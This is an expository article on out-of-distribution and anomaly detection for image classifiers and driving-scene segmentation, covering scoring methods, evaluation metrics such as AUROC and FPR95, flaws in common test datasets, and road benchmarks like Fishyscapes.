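# Shared benchmarks and challenges for anomaly and out-of-distribution detection

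## What these detectors do and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the problem of recognizing when an input to a machine-learning model belongs to none of the categories in the model's training data. A classifier returns one category from a fixed list for every input, even when none of them fits. An OOD detector adds a second output, a number that should be high when the input is outside those categories. The term dates from 2017, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), and most work since then has been on images.

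The usual example comes from driving. A segmentation network assigns a category to each pixel of a camera image. Cityscapes, a standard dataset of street scenes for training such networks, has 19 categories, including road and car. Suppose a crate has fallen off a lorry and lies in the lane. None of the categories fits the crate, so the network has to mislabel its pixels. If it labels them "road" with high confidence, nothing in the output indicates that the car should brake. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) lists lost cargo, wildlife and debris among the hazards that a vehicle must react to even when its training data contained nothing like them. The paper adds that segmentation models often make confident errors on unknown inputs because they have no mechanism for marking anything as unknown.

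Safety researchers took up the problem because such failures give no warning. A system that can flag an unfamiliar input can slow down or hand over to a person before the error does harm. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gave AI safety as a motive. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) propose OOD detection as a way to catch "unknown unknowns" and rare extreme events, citing *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021).

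### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of shift

An in-distribution (ID) input is the same kind of data as the training set and belongs to one of its categories. CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs used in nearly every paper in the field, has ten categories, including airplane and truck. For a classifier trained on it, a new photograph of a truck is ID, and a photograph of an apple or a mountain is out-of-distribution (OOD).

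Zhang and colleagues write the detector as a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$. The detector flags input $x$ as OOD if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and otherwise keeps the classifier's answer. Many papers use the opposite sign, so that a high score means "familiar", but this doesn't affect how well the score separates ID from OOD inputs. An engineer chooses the threshold separately, and in practice has to do so without knowing what OOD inputs will turn up. A common method is to set it so that 95% of held-out ID data passes, which means accepting false alarms on the other 5%.

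A distribution can shift in two ways. For a classifier of animals, a sharp, well-lit photograph of a car is a semantic shift, because a car is not one of the classifier's classes. A blurry photograph of a dog is a covariate shift, because only the look of the picture has changed. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, a semantic shift changes the distribution of labels, $P(Y)$, while a covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, and leaves the set of labels alone. Mainstream OOD detection aims to flag semantic shifts like the car. The detector should accept the blurry dog, and the classifier should still label it a dog, which is tested in a version of the task called full-spectrum detection.

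In some applications, a detector should reject the blurry picture too. Yang and colleagues give the example of medical images, where a cautious hospital may want predictions only on scans that closely match the training data. They therefore offer a second definition, in which OOD inputs are those that a model cannot generalise to or that its designers do not want it to generalise to. This definition is sensible, but it makes the right answer depend on the designers' intentions, which a benchmark has to fix in advance.

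### Neighbouring tasks

Open-set recognition has almost the same aim as OOD detection, which is to classify the known categories correctly and reject the rest. The main difference is how the tests are built. An open-set benchmark typically splits one dataset, for instance with six handwritten digits as known and the other four as unknown. An OOD benchmark takes one whole dataset as ID and uses other datasets as OOD. Digits from a single dataset share the same paper, pen and scanner, so a detector has to rely on their shape, whereas separate datasets may also differ in sharpness, framing or colour, and a detector can succeed by using those differences. Open-set recognition also discourages extra training data, because its theory requires a guaranteed bound on the risk of accepting unknown inputs. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai,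 Yang and colleagues (2024) searched the top conferences and journals up to June 2024 for work on these tasks with models trained on both images and text. They found no open-set papers and concluded that OOD detection had absorbed the field.

Anomaly detection treats everything normal as one group. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) points out that it typically trains on normal samples alone, without category labels. In factory inspection, the anomaly is often a scratch on a familiar part. This is a covariate shift, which a detector for animal photographs should ignore. Papers use the term "anomaly" inconsistently. Shoeb and colleagues reserve it for a rare instance of a known category, such as an odd-looking vehicle, while much of the driving literature uses "anomaly segmentation" for OOD detection on every pixel, which also locates the unknown object. The road benchmarks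 made the second usage standard.

Misclassification detection aims to flag inputs from known classes that the classifier labels wrongly, such as a cat labelled "dog" when "cat" is one of the available labels. Hendrycks and Gimpel posed this problem alongside OOD detection and used the same score for both, with good results on each. The two goals can still conflict, because flagging a misclassified cat is a success in misclassification detection but a false alarm in OOD detection.

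Models such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with text and can sort pictures into any categories a user names, complicate the definition further. CLIP's training data is so broad that few inputs count as "unlike the training data." Miyai and colleagues therefore define an input as OOD for such models if it belongs to none of the categories the user named, regardless of what was in the training data.

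### How the basic detectors produce a score

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. The last layer of a classifier computes one number per category, the logit $z_c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) takes the largest of these and uses its negative as the OOD score. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline but warned that, on its own, the probability is a poor measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, the top probability averaged 91%. MSP still separated noise from digits fairly well, because detection depends only on how inputs rank, and most real digits got an even higher probability.

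MSP works poorly when many categories look alike. A classifier with the categories husky, malamute and teapot might give a clear photograph of a husky the logits 10, 10 and 0, because the two breeds look so similar. The top probability is then only 50%. An unfamiliar object might get the logits 3, 0 and 0, with a top probability of 91%, so MSP ranks the husky as more anomalous. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the largest logit itself, before the softmax, again with the sign flipped. The husky then scores −10 and the unfamiliar object −3, which correctly ranks the unfamiliar object as more anomalous.

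The comparison of the two scores used AUROC, the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. On CIFAR-10, the change made almost no difference (90.08% against 90.22%). On Places365, which has 365 scene types, the average AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8%, but about half of that gain came from one test set of computer-generated blobs. On photographs of scene types outside the 365, which are closer to what a deployed system would meet, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%.

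Another approach leaves the output layer alone and looks one step earlier, at the feature vector $f(x)$ that the network computes just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, averaged the feature vectors of each training category to get a class mean $\mu_c$, and estimated one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all categories together. The OOD score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean:

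$$S(x) = \min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance shrinks distances along directions in which training features vary a lot and stretches them along directions in which they hardly vary. A small deviation in a low-variance direction can therefore add more to the distance than a large one in a high-variance direction. With CIFAR-10 as ID, house numbers from the SVHN dataset as OOD, and a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, MSP rejected 32% of the house numbers and the plain distance rejected 55%. The distance method reached 96% only after it was extended to nudge each image slightly in the direction that raises its confidence score before measuring, and to combine distances from several layers of the network with weights fitted on validation samples.

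Class means are a sensible summary if the features of each class form a roughly Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the features of trained networks and found that they did not form such clouds. Their alternative, which does not need this assumption, scales every feature vector to length one, stores those of the training set, and scores a new input by the distance to its k-th closest stored vector, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. They report that without the scaling, nearest-neighbour distance on an ordinary classifier performs poorly. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold without any OOD data, by computing the same distance for all n reference points, sorting the distances, and taking the one at position n(1 − α), where α is the accepted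 share of false alarms.

On the same CIFAR-10 network, at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the nearest-neighbour detector wrongly accepted an average of 29% of OOD images across datasets, and the Mahalanobis detector 38%. The Mahalanobis detector did much better on SVHN (9% wrongly accepted, against 28%) but much worse on photographs of scenes (84% against 48%), so testing on only one of those datasets would have given a misleading ranking.

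All four of these are post-hoc detectors. They work on a classifier that somebody has already trained, and they leave it unchanged, which is a large part of their appeal, since retraining a production model is expensive. (The nearest-neighbour detector does have to keep the training features in memory.)

Outlier exposure changes the classifier instead. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained on two streams of data at once: the usual labelled images, and a large, varied collection of outliers. On the labelled images the network learns as usual. On the outliers, a second term in the training objective pushes its probabilities towards an even spread over all categories:

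$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[H(\mathcal{U};\,p(x'))\right]$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$, and $\lambda$ (unrelated to the detection threshold) sets how much the outliers count in training (0.5 in the image experiments). After training, the score is plain MSP again, but unfamiliar inputs now tend to get low confidence. For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures, with the CIFAR images removed. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the test outliers, the share of ID images wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. Using noise-distorted images as the training outliers did not help, because the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other outliers. The method assumes that what the network learns from the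 sample outliers carries over to outliers not seen in training, and how far it does depends on how similar the two are.

### AUROC, and two meanings of FPR95

A small made-up example shows what the standard measures do. A detector scores 40 inputs, 20 ID and 20 OOD. Of the ID inputs, 15 get a score of one and 5 get a three. Of the OOD inputs, 18 get a four and 2 get a two. Moving the threshold gives these outcomes:

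| Flag if the score is at least | OOD inputs caught | ID inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| 3 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| 2 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| 1 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs flagged as the threshold moves. It is easier to compute as the share of pairs, each with one OOD and one ID input, in which the OOD input has the higher score. Here there are 20 × 20 = 400 pairs. The OOD input scores higher in all of them except the 2 × 5 = 10 pairs where it scores two and the ID input scores three, so AUROC is 390/400, or 97.5%. A tie would count as half, and guessing gives 50%. Switching which group is called positive doesn't change AUROC, as long as the sign of the score is also flipped.

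AUROC uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them. If every four in the example were replaced with 3.01, AUROC would still be 97.5%, but the best threshold would have to lie within a gap of 0.01. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that AUROC neglects the threshold and propose the area under the threshold curve, a measure that penalises poor separation between the two groups.

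FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, describes a single threshold, and its value depends on which group is positive. If OOD is positive, the detector must flag at least 19 of the 20 OOD inputs. Flagging only the fours catches 18, so the threshold has to drop to two, and the detector then also flags the five ID inputs that scored three. FPR95 is 5/20, or 25%. If ID is positive, the detector must accept at least 19 of the 20 ID inputs. To do so it has to accept scores up to three, which includes the two OOD inputs that scored two. FPR95 is then 2/20, or 10%.

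So two papers could report 25% and 10% for this detector on the same 40 inputs, under the same metric name. Both would be right, because one figure measures how many false alarms come with catching nearly every unknown, and the other measures how many unknowns get through when nearly every known input passes. The ID-positive version has a practical advantage because an engineer can set its threshold before deployment, from ID data alone. The OOD-positive version suits cases like the crate on the road, where the detector must miss almost nothing.

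Papers disagree on whether ID or OOD samples count as the positive class. The paper that introduced the ODIN detector, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), took ID as positive, as did Lee and colleagues and Sun and colleagues. The outlier exposure paper, OpenOOD v1.5 and the survey by Shoeb and colleagues take OOD as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) named the two versions FPR95-OOD and FPR95-ID, and observed that papers which cite one another switch between them without saying so. The split has continued since then, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) reports the ID-positive figure, though it states the definition.

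It is hard to say how much confusion this has caused. For plain MSP on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 57.67%, and the outlier exposure paper reports 34.9%. The two papers treat opposite classes as positive, but they also use different networks and test datasets, so the reported numbers don't show how much of the gap comes from the choice of positive class.

### Why rare anomalies need average precision

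Half of the inputs in the example above were OOD. In a street scene nearly all of the pixels are normal, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. For example, an image might have 10,000 pixels, of which 100 belong to an unknown object. If a detector catches 95 of them at a false alarm rate of 5%, its AUROC is at least 90%, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 normal pixels. Only 95 of the 590 flagged pixels, or 16%, are part of the object. With equal numbers of normal and anomalous pixels, the same two rates would mean that 95% of the flagged pixels were anomalous.

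Anomalies can be even rarer in real images. Hendrycks and colleagues found that they fill 0.11% of the picture on average in Lost and Found, a dataset of small hazards on roads. At that rate, roughly one in fifty pixels flagged by the detector in the example would be anomalous.

The 16% is the precision, the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous. Recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP, also written AUPRC or AUPR) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A detector that guesses at random gets an AP about equal to the share of pixels that are anomalous, which is 1% in this image, while its AUROC would be 50%. AP is therefore a much harsher measure than AUROC when anomalies are rare, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the share of anomalies.

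AP also changes with the choice of positive class, and Hendrycks and Gimpel reported it both ways. With CIFAR-10 as ID and a pool of scene photographs and noise as OOD, MSP had an AUROC of 96%. Its AP was 98% with OOD as positive, where guessing would have scored 76%. With ID as positive, its AP was 88%, which is arguably more impressive because guessing would have scored only 24%.

AP and FPR95 can disagree. In the comparison by Shoeb and colleagues on a filtered version of Lost and Found, a method listed as LR has the second-highest AP of sixteen methods, 83.7%, but an FPR95 of 100%. This can happen when most obstacle pixels rank near the top but more than 5% rank at the very bottom, because detecting 95% of them then requires flagging the entire image. Those low-ranked pixels reduce AP only slightly, even though they raise FPR95 to its maximum. Neither metric shows whether the missed pixels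 are the edges of many objects or the whole of a few small ones, so some road benchmarks add component-level scores that count objects instead of pixels.

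## 2017 to 2021: each paper chooses its own test datasets

To test their baseline, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on one dataset, then combined that dataset's test images with images from another existing dataset that belonged to none of the classifier's categories. They used AUROC to measure how well MSP told the two sets of images apart. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), this design was appealing because anyone could repeat the test by downloading two public datasets, whereas earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often relied on low-quality or proprietary data.

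Hendrycks and Gimpel got an AUROC of 95% with CIFAR-10 as ID and SUN, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of scene, as OOD. The AUROC was 91% with CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, as ID. A classifier of handwritten digits reached 96% against handwritten characters from other alphabets but only 85% against letters in printed typefaces. The CIFAR-100 classifier did worse on random noise (88%) than on scenes, so noise was not always the easiest case.

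The paper also covered text, where the results varied more. A word tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal detected words from tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but only 61% for words from blogs, which are closer in style to newspapers. In another test, training on 15 newsgroup topics and treating five others as OOD gave an AUROC of 75%. The same detector could therefore score very well or poorly depending on the OOD data. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered their tasks as a standard, but later researchers mostly kept the general setup and picked their own datasets.

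### Resized images that gave themselves away

The ODIN detector, published in 2017, modifies MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a large number, the temperature, before applying the softmax, and it shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. Both steps are meant to widen the gap between ID and OOD scores. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* reports that, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the share of OOD images wrongly accepted fell from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3% with ODIN.

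Two of the OOD datasets in the ODIN paper were LSUN, which contains scenes, and Tiny ImageNet, which contains 200 categories of mostly objects and animals. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide and high, so the paper cropped or shrank the larger pictures to that size and released the resulting files. Many later papers reused them.

The shrunken versions were faulty. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, noticed that they contained artificial noise from a broken resizing operation. To find out how much this mattered, they built a detector that knows nothing about categories and uses no neural network. It computes an image's total variation, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, and compares it with the average over the training images:

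$$s(x) = \left|\,\mathrm{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mathrm{TV}(x_m)\right|$$

A photograph of clear sky has a low total variation, and a speckled image has a high one. Tack and colleagues also made new versions of both datasets with a sound resizing routine. The table compares the smoothness score with MSP on an ordinary classifier, with CIFAR-10 as ID (AUROC, %):

| OOD dataset | Smoothness score | MSP |
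|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original resized files | 95.7 | 90.7 |
| ImageNet, original resized files | 90.5 | 88.3 |
| LSUN, fixed | 44.1 | 87.5 |
| ImageNet, fixed | 52.8 | 87.4 |
| SVHN house numbers | 85.9 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1 | 85.8 |

Measuring smoothness worked better than using a trained classifier's confidence on the original files, but it performed close to chance on the fixed files.

The artifacts helped some detectors more than others. MSP lost only one to three points on the fixed files, while a detector trained to predict how far an image had been rotated fell from 89.2% to 77.7% on LSUN. The comparison is not exact, because the fixed datasets also contain different photographs. The SVHN row shows that files without artifacts can have the same weakness. House numbers differ from photographs of objects in smoothness, so a detector can find most of them without recognizing anything.

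OpenOOD v1.5, a later benchmark, excludes the faulty files. In their paper on it, Zhang and colleagues note that PyTorch-OOD, a software library for evaluating detectors, still included them.

### Dogs that counted as unknown

Tiny ImageNet was also a flawed OOD dataset for CIFAR-10 because their categories overlap. CIFAR-10 has categories for dogs and cats, and Tiny ImageNet contains six dog breeds, including golden retrievers and Chihuahuas, and three kinds of cat. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, estimated that about 15% of Tiny ImageNet's test images show CIFAR-10 categories. The benchmark counted a detector as wrong whenever it accepted one of these images as in-distribution.

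This contamination limits the AUROC a detector can reach by judging only what an image shows. Even if it perfectly separated known from unknown categories, it would do no better than chance on the contaminated 15%, because it could not tell a Tiny ImageNet dog from a CIFAR dog. Its AUROC would be about 0.85 × 100% + 0.15 × 50% = 92.5%. But Yang and colleagues measured 99.8% for ODIN and 99.9% for MCD, a method that trains two classifier heads to disagree on outliers. Scores that high suggest that the detectors were recognizing which dataset an image came from.

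Yang and colleagues relabelled the overlapping images as in-distribution. They first relabelled whole categories, such as the dog breeds, and then searched the images in other categories by hand for known objects. ODIN's AUROC fell to 88.8% and its FPR95 rose from 0.46% to 55.0%. MCD's FPR95 rose from 0.01% to 68.6%.

Much of the jump in FPR95 follows arithmetically from the relabelling. If about 1,500 of Tiny ImageNet's 10,000 test images join the 10,000 from CIFAR-10, they make up 13% of the new ID set. To accept 95% of that set, a detector that separates the two sources perfectly but ignores content would have to accept all the CIFAR images and about 62% of the moved ones. It can't distinguish the moved images from the rest of Tiny ImageNet, so it would also accept about 62% of the true OOD images. That is close to the reported figures, assuming that FPR95 here means the share of OOD images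 accepted, as in the ODIN paper. The same detector would have an AUROC of about 93%, somewhat higher than ODIN's and MCD's, so relabelling may not explain the whole drop in AUROC.

Later work adopted the correction, at least in part. OpenOOD removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet, and researchers later found similar contamination in the larger test sets built for ImageNet classifiers. Yang and colleagues also proposed training on unlabelled images that mix known and unknown categories, since images collected from the web inevitably contain both. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still uses this setting. It sorts the mixture into likely ID images, likely OOD images and a third group of images, which it discards because the model's predictions for them are uncertain.

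### Open-set papers use a different test

Researchers in open-set recognition largely avoided these faults by splitting a single dataset, for instance into six known CIFAR-10 categories and four unknown ones.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a problem with six known and four unknown categories is too small to show much about real applications, which involve many more of both. The results also can't be compared with those from OOD papers. An AUROC for a six-category classifier tested on four held-out categories measures something different from an AUROC for a ten-category classifier tested on street scenes, even if both classifiers are trained on CIFAR-10 and use the same detector. As a result, the two groups developed methods separately and rarely found out whose worked better.

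One compromise is to use two whole datasets with a common origin. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images but have different categories. Using one as ID and the other as OOD keeps differences in image quality small without cutting either dataset down. This pairing is also a harder test than most of the pairs commonly used in OOD papers.

### Generative models prefer the wrong images

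The detectors discussed so far start from a classifier, which learns to tell categories apart. A more direct approach is to learn what the training data looks like. A generative model can estimate a probability density $p(x)$ over whole images, and an image with very low density should be unlike anything in the training set. Researchers had suggested using density this way since at least 1994, and many regarded it as a safeguard against overconfident classifiers.

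In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with Glow, a model that can compute the density of any image exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and measured the average bits per dimension for several sets of images. Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of colour values in the image, so a lower number means the model assigns the image a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits. Images of house numbers from SVHN, which was not used in training, averaged 2.389.

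A CIFAR-sized image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits over the whole image. The model assigns a typical house-number image a likelihood about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical image from its training dataset.

The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted, so a few odd images could not explain the result. The same effect appeared with two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, and with other datasets. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing, and one trained on celebrity faces gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces. But a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

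Nalisnick and colleagues looked for the cause in the way Glow computes density. The model transforms an image $x$ into a code $z = f(x)$ and adds two terms:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the density of the code, and the second measures how much the transformation stretches or shrinks space around the image. House numbers scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 images on the first term, as they should, but much higher on the second. The second term therefore seemed to be the cause, but house numbers still came out as more likely when the model was retrained with a version of $f$ for which this term is the same for every image.

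Their analysis of this simpler model traces the effect to the means and variances of the two datasets and to the curvature of the learned density. For example, a bell curve's density is highest at the centre, but most samples from it fall some way to either side. A second dataset whose values all bunch near the centre will have a higher average density than the curve's own samples, even though it looks nothing like them as a group. This also explains the asymmetry, because a narrow curve gives low density to widely spread data.

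Plain likelihood did far worse than chance as an OOD detector for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where Tack and colleagues list an AUROC of 8.3%. Reversing the sign of the score would give 91.7%, but nobody could know in advance to reverse it, and on resized ImageNet the unreversed score was better than chance (about 65%).

Researchers soon proposed corrections. One adjusts the likelihood for the complexity of the image, and with Glow it raised AUROC on SVHN to 95.0%. On CIFAR-100, the same method reached only 73.6% with Glow and 53.5% with PixelCNN++. Testing only on SVHN, the well-known failure case, would have made the problem look nearly solved.

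### Three detectors on sixteen pairs

By 2021, papers had compared each of MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance favourably with earlier methods or used it as a baseline. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) asked whether any of the three was better in general. They trained the same type of network in the same way on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and tested it on seven OOD datasets, leaving out pairs of training and test datasets that overlapped heavily, which gave 16 combinations. None of the detectors could use OOD samples for tuning, so ODIN ran at a fixed temperature without perturbing the input images, and the Mahalanobis detector used only one layer.

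No detector won everywhere. ODIN had a higher AUROC than MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs, and Mahalanobis also beat MSP on 14. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12. Some of the individual results (AUROC, %) show how the order changes:

| ID | OOD | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 78.5 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.0 | 95.7 | 95.1 |
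| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 80.7 | 81.2 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 74.3 | 67.6 | 76.0 |

Mahalanobis was the best of the three methods with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, but the worst when the two datasets swapped roles.

Six of the 16 pairs used the faulty resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, and Mahalanobis beat ODIN on all six. Without them, its lead shrinks to six pairs out of ten. This weakens the case for a milder conclusion based on the full win counts, where 12 or 14 wins out of 16 is a fairly consistent lead. Tajwar and colleagues also knew that Tiny ImageNet contained some categories similar to those in CIFAR. Although their study was about evaluation problems, they kept the dataset, partly because earlier papers had used it.

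The ranking also depended on the amount of training data. With only 10% of the ID images used for training, ODIN beat Mahalanobis on 13 of the 16 pairs. The paper attributes the reversal to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate well. A ranking from the full CIFAR training set could mislead a team with a small medical dataset, for example.

To show that such reversals don't have to come from implementation details, Tajwar and colleagues built two toy datasets of points on a plane. In the first, two known classes form tight clusters along a diagonal, and the unknown points form another cluster farther along the same line. A linear classifier draws its boundary between the known clusters. The unknown points lie far from that boundary, so the classifier is more confident about them than about the known ones, and MSP gets an AUROC of 0%. Distance to the nearest training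 point gets 100%, because the unknown cluster is far from all the training data.

In the second toy dataset, the unknown points sit between the two known classes, close to the boundary. The classifier assigns them low confidence, so MSP gets 100%. But one of the known classes has a few stray points near the unknown cluster, while most of its other points are spread out in a ring. The unknown points are close to some training data as a result, and the distance method gets 32.5%. Both methods classify the known points perfectly in both toy datasets, so accuracy on known data can't be used to choose between the detectors.

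Tajwar and colleagues concluded that "detect anything outside the training distribution" is too broad a problem for one method to solve, and they called for narrower settings in which methods rank consistently. They tested three detectors on small images, which is limited evidence for such a general claim, but no method was best overall when OpenOOD later compared about forty. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that, on several datasets they constructed, the choice of OOD setting affected results more than the choice of detector. They also found some existing benchmarks too easy to be informative, while others included OOD images that are practically impossible to detect.

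### A chart of more than 100 papers

Zhang and colleagues documented how common it was for researchers to choose their own test datasets. They collected more than 100 recent papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition from leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences, and drew a box for each. Each column in a box stands for an ID dataset, and the coloured blocks in it stand for the OOD datasets that the paper tested against it. The colours form no consistent pattern from box to box, as they would if researchers had shared a standard test. Hatching marks the papers that used unrealistic or faulty data. They say the inconsistency continued even after the first version of OpenOOD came out in 2022.

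In the chart, papers often used different OOD datasets even when they shared an ID dataset, so readers could seldom check a claim of progress by comparing two papers. The chart can't show how many published rankings would change under a common test.

Zhang and colleagues blame three pitfalls for the difficulty of tracking progress. One is terminology, because researchers who call their subject "OOD detection" may overlook work published as "open-set recognition" or "novelty detection", and vice versa. (The paper by Tack and colleagues has "novelty detection" in its title but mostly uses "OOD detection" in the text.) Another is the inconsistent choice of datasets, which was worse in the OOD literature than in open-set recognition, where the tests were more uniform but much smaller.

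The last pitfall is faulty practice, especially giving a method access to the OOD data it will be tested on. Some papers trained on such data, and others, including the ODIN paper, used it to choose settings. In experiments by Tajwar and colleagues with CIFAR-100 as ID and SVHN as OOD, tuning ODIN on OOD samples raised its AUROC from 81.2% with fixed settings to 96.2%.

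## 2016 to 2021: road obstacles and the Fishyscapes benchmark

By 2019, researchers working on self-driving cars had most of what they needed for a shared anomaly detection test, which image classification still lacked. Cityscapes had a fixed list of categories, and anyone could download its labelled images and networks already trained on them. The unknown objects were also realistic, since a car may well encounter a dog or lost cargo, whereas a deployed classifier of airplanes and trucks is unlikely to be given pictures of house numbers.

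Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, pointed out that hardly anyone had checked whether OOD detectors that worked on small images also worked with the much larger networks used for street scenes. In the paper's opening example, a leading network confidently labels a tiger as a person. Their workshop version, *Fishyscapes*, instead shows a dog labeled as road, which is a worse mistake because a car would brake for a person.

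### Lost cargo, rendered streets and web photographs

*Lost and Found* (2016) introduced the first public dataset of small hazards and lost cargo on the road. It has 112 stereo video sequences from 13 street settings, with 37 types of obstacle. According to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), the recordings are from the Stuttgart area, and the objects include toys, animals, harmless items and people. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, note that nine objects in the test split were previously unseen, which makes the dataset suitable for anomaly segmentation even though its makers described it as being for small obstacle detection.

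The original labels were a poor fit for that use. They outline the obstacles precisely and the road roughly, and leave out the rest of the scene. A detector scored on them only has to tell a box from asphalt, which has a very different texture. It doesn't have to score the box higher than every building front in view, which is harder. Some of the labeled hazards were also children and bicycles, which Cityscapes networks are already trained to recognize.

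Two more datasets appeared in 2019. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed the largest-logit score, published StreetHazards, a set of computer-rendered street scenes with unfamiliar objects. Rendering makes lighting and placement consistent, but the network has to train on rendered streets too, so good results may not carry over to photographs. StreetHazards also has no labels for individual objects and no category for unclassifiable pixels. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) gives this as the reason for not testing its detector there.

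Road Anomaly, released with a detector based on image resynthesis, consists of 60 web photographs of things like animals and rocks on or near roads. The photographs are real and varied, but the dataset is small, and anyone can tune a detector on it because it is public.

### The three Fishyscapes test sets

Fishyscapes went online in August 2019 with two datasets of pasted objects and one of real objects. For Fishyscapes Static, the organisers took scenes from the Cityscapes validation set and pasted in objects from Pascal VOC, a general photo dataset with object outlines. They used twelve categories that Cityscapes lacks, including cow, sofa and aeroplane. A script sets each object's size and position at random, though it places mammals more often in the lower half of the picture and birds more often in the upper half. Only the area showing the recording car is off limits, so a sofa can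 hang in front of a building. The organisers accepted this because they wanted almost every pixel to have a similar chance of being anomalous.

They also added synthetic fog to the background of some images. Cityscapes is public, so someone could otherwise cheat by comparing each test image with the original photograph to find the pasted object.

Fishyscapes Web works in much the same way, but its objects come from the internet. A script uses a changing list of keywords to find recently uploaded images with transparent backgrounds, and a person removes those with watermarks or decorative borders. The plan was to renew the set every three months.

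The organisers worked hard to hide the traces left by pasting objects into images. They softened each object's outline, moved its brightness towards that of the pixels it covered and added colour noise. From June 2019 they also matched its colours to the scene and imitated camera effects by adding motion blur, position-dependent blur and a glow like that in an overexposed picture. They could not add correct shadows because they had no 3D models of the objects.

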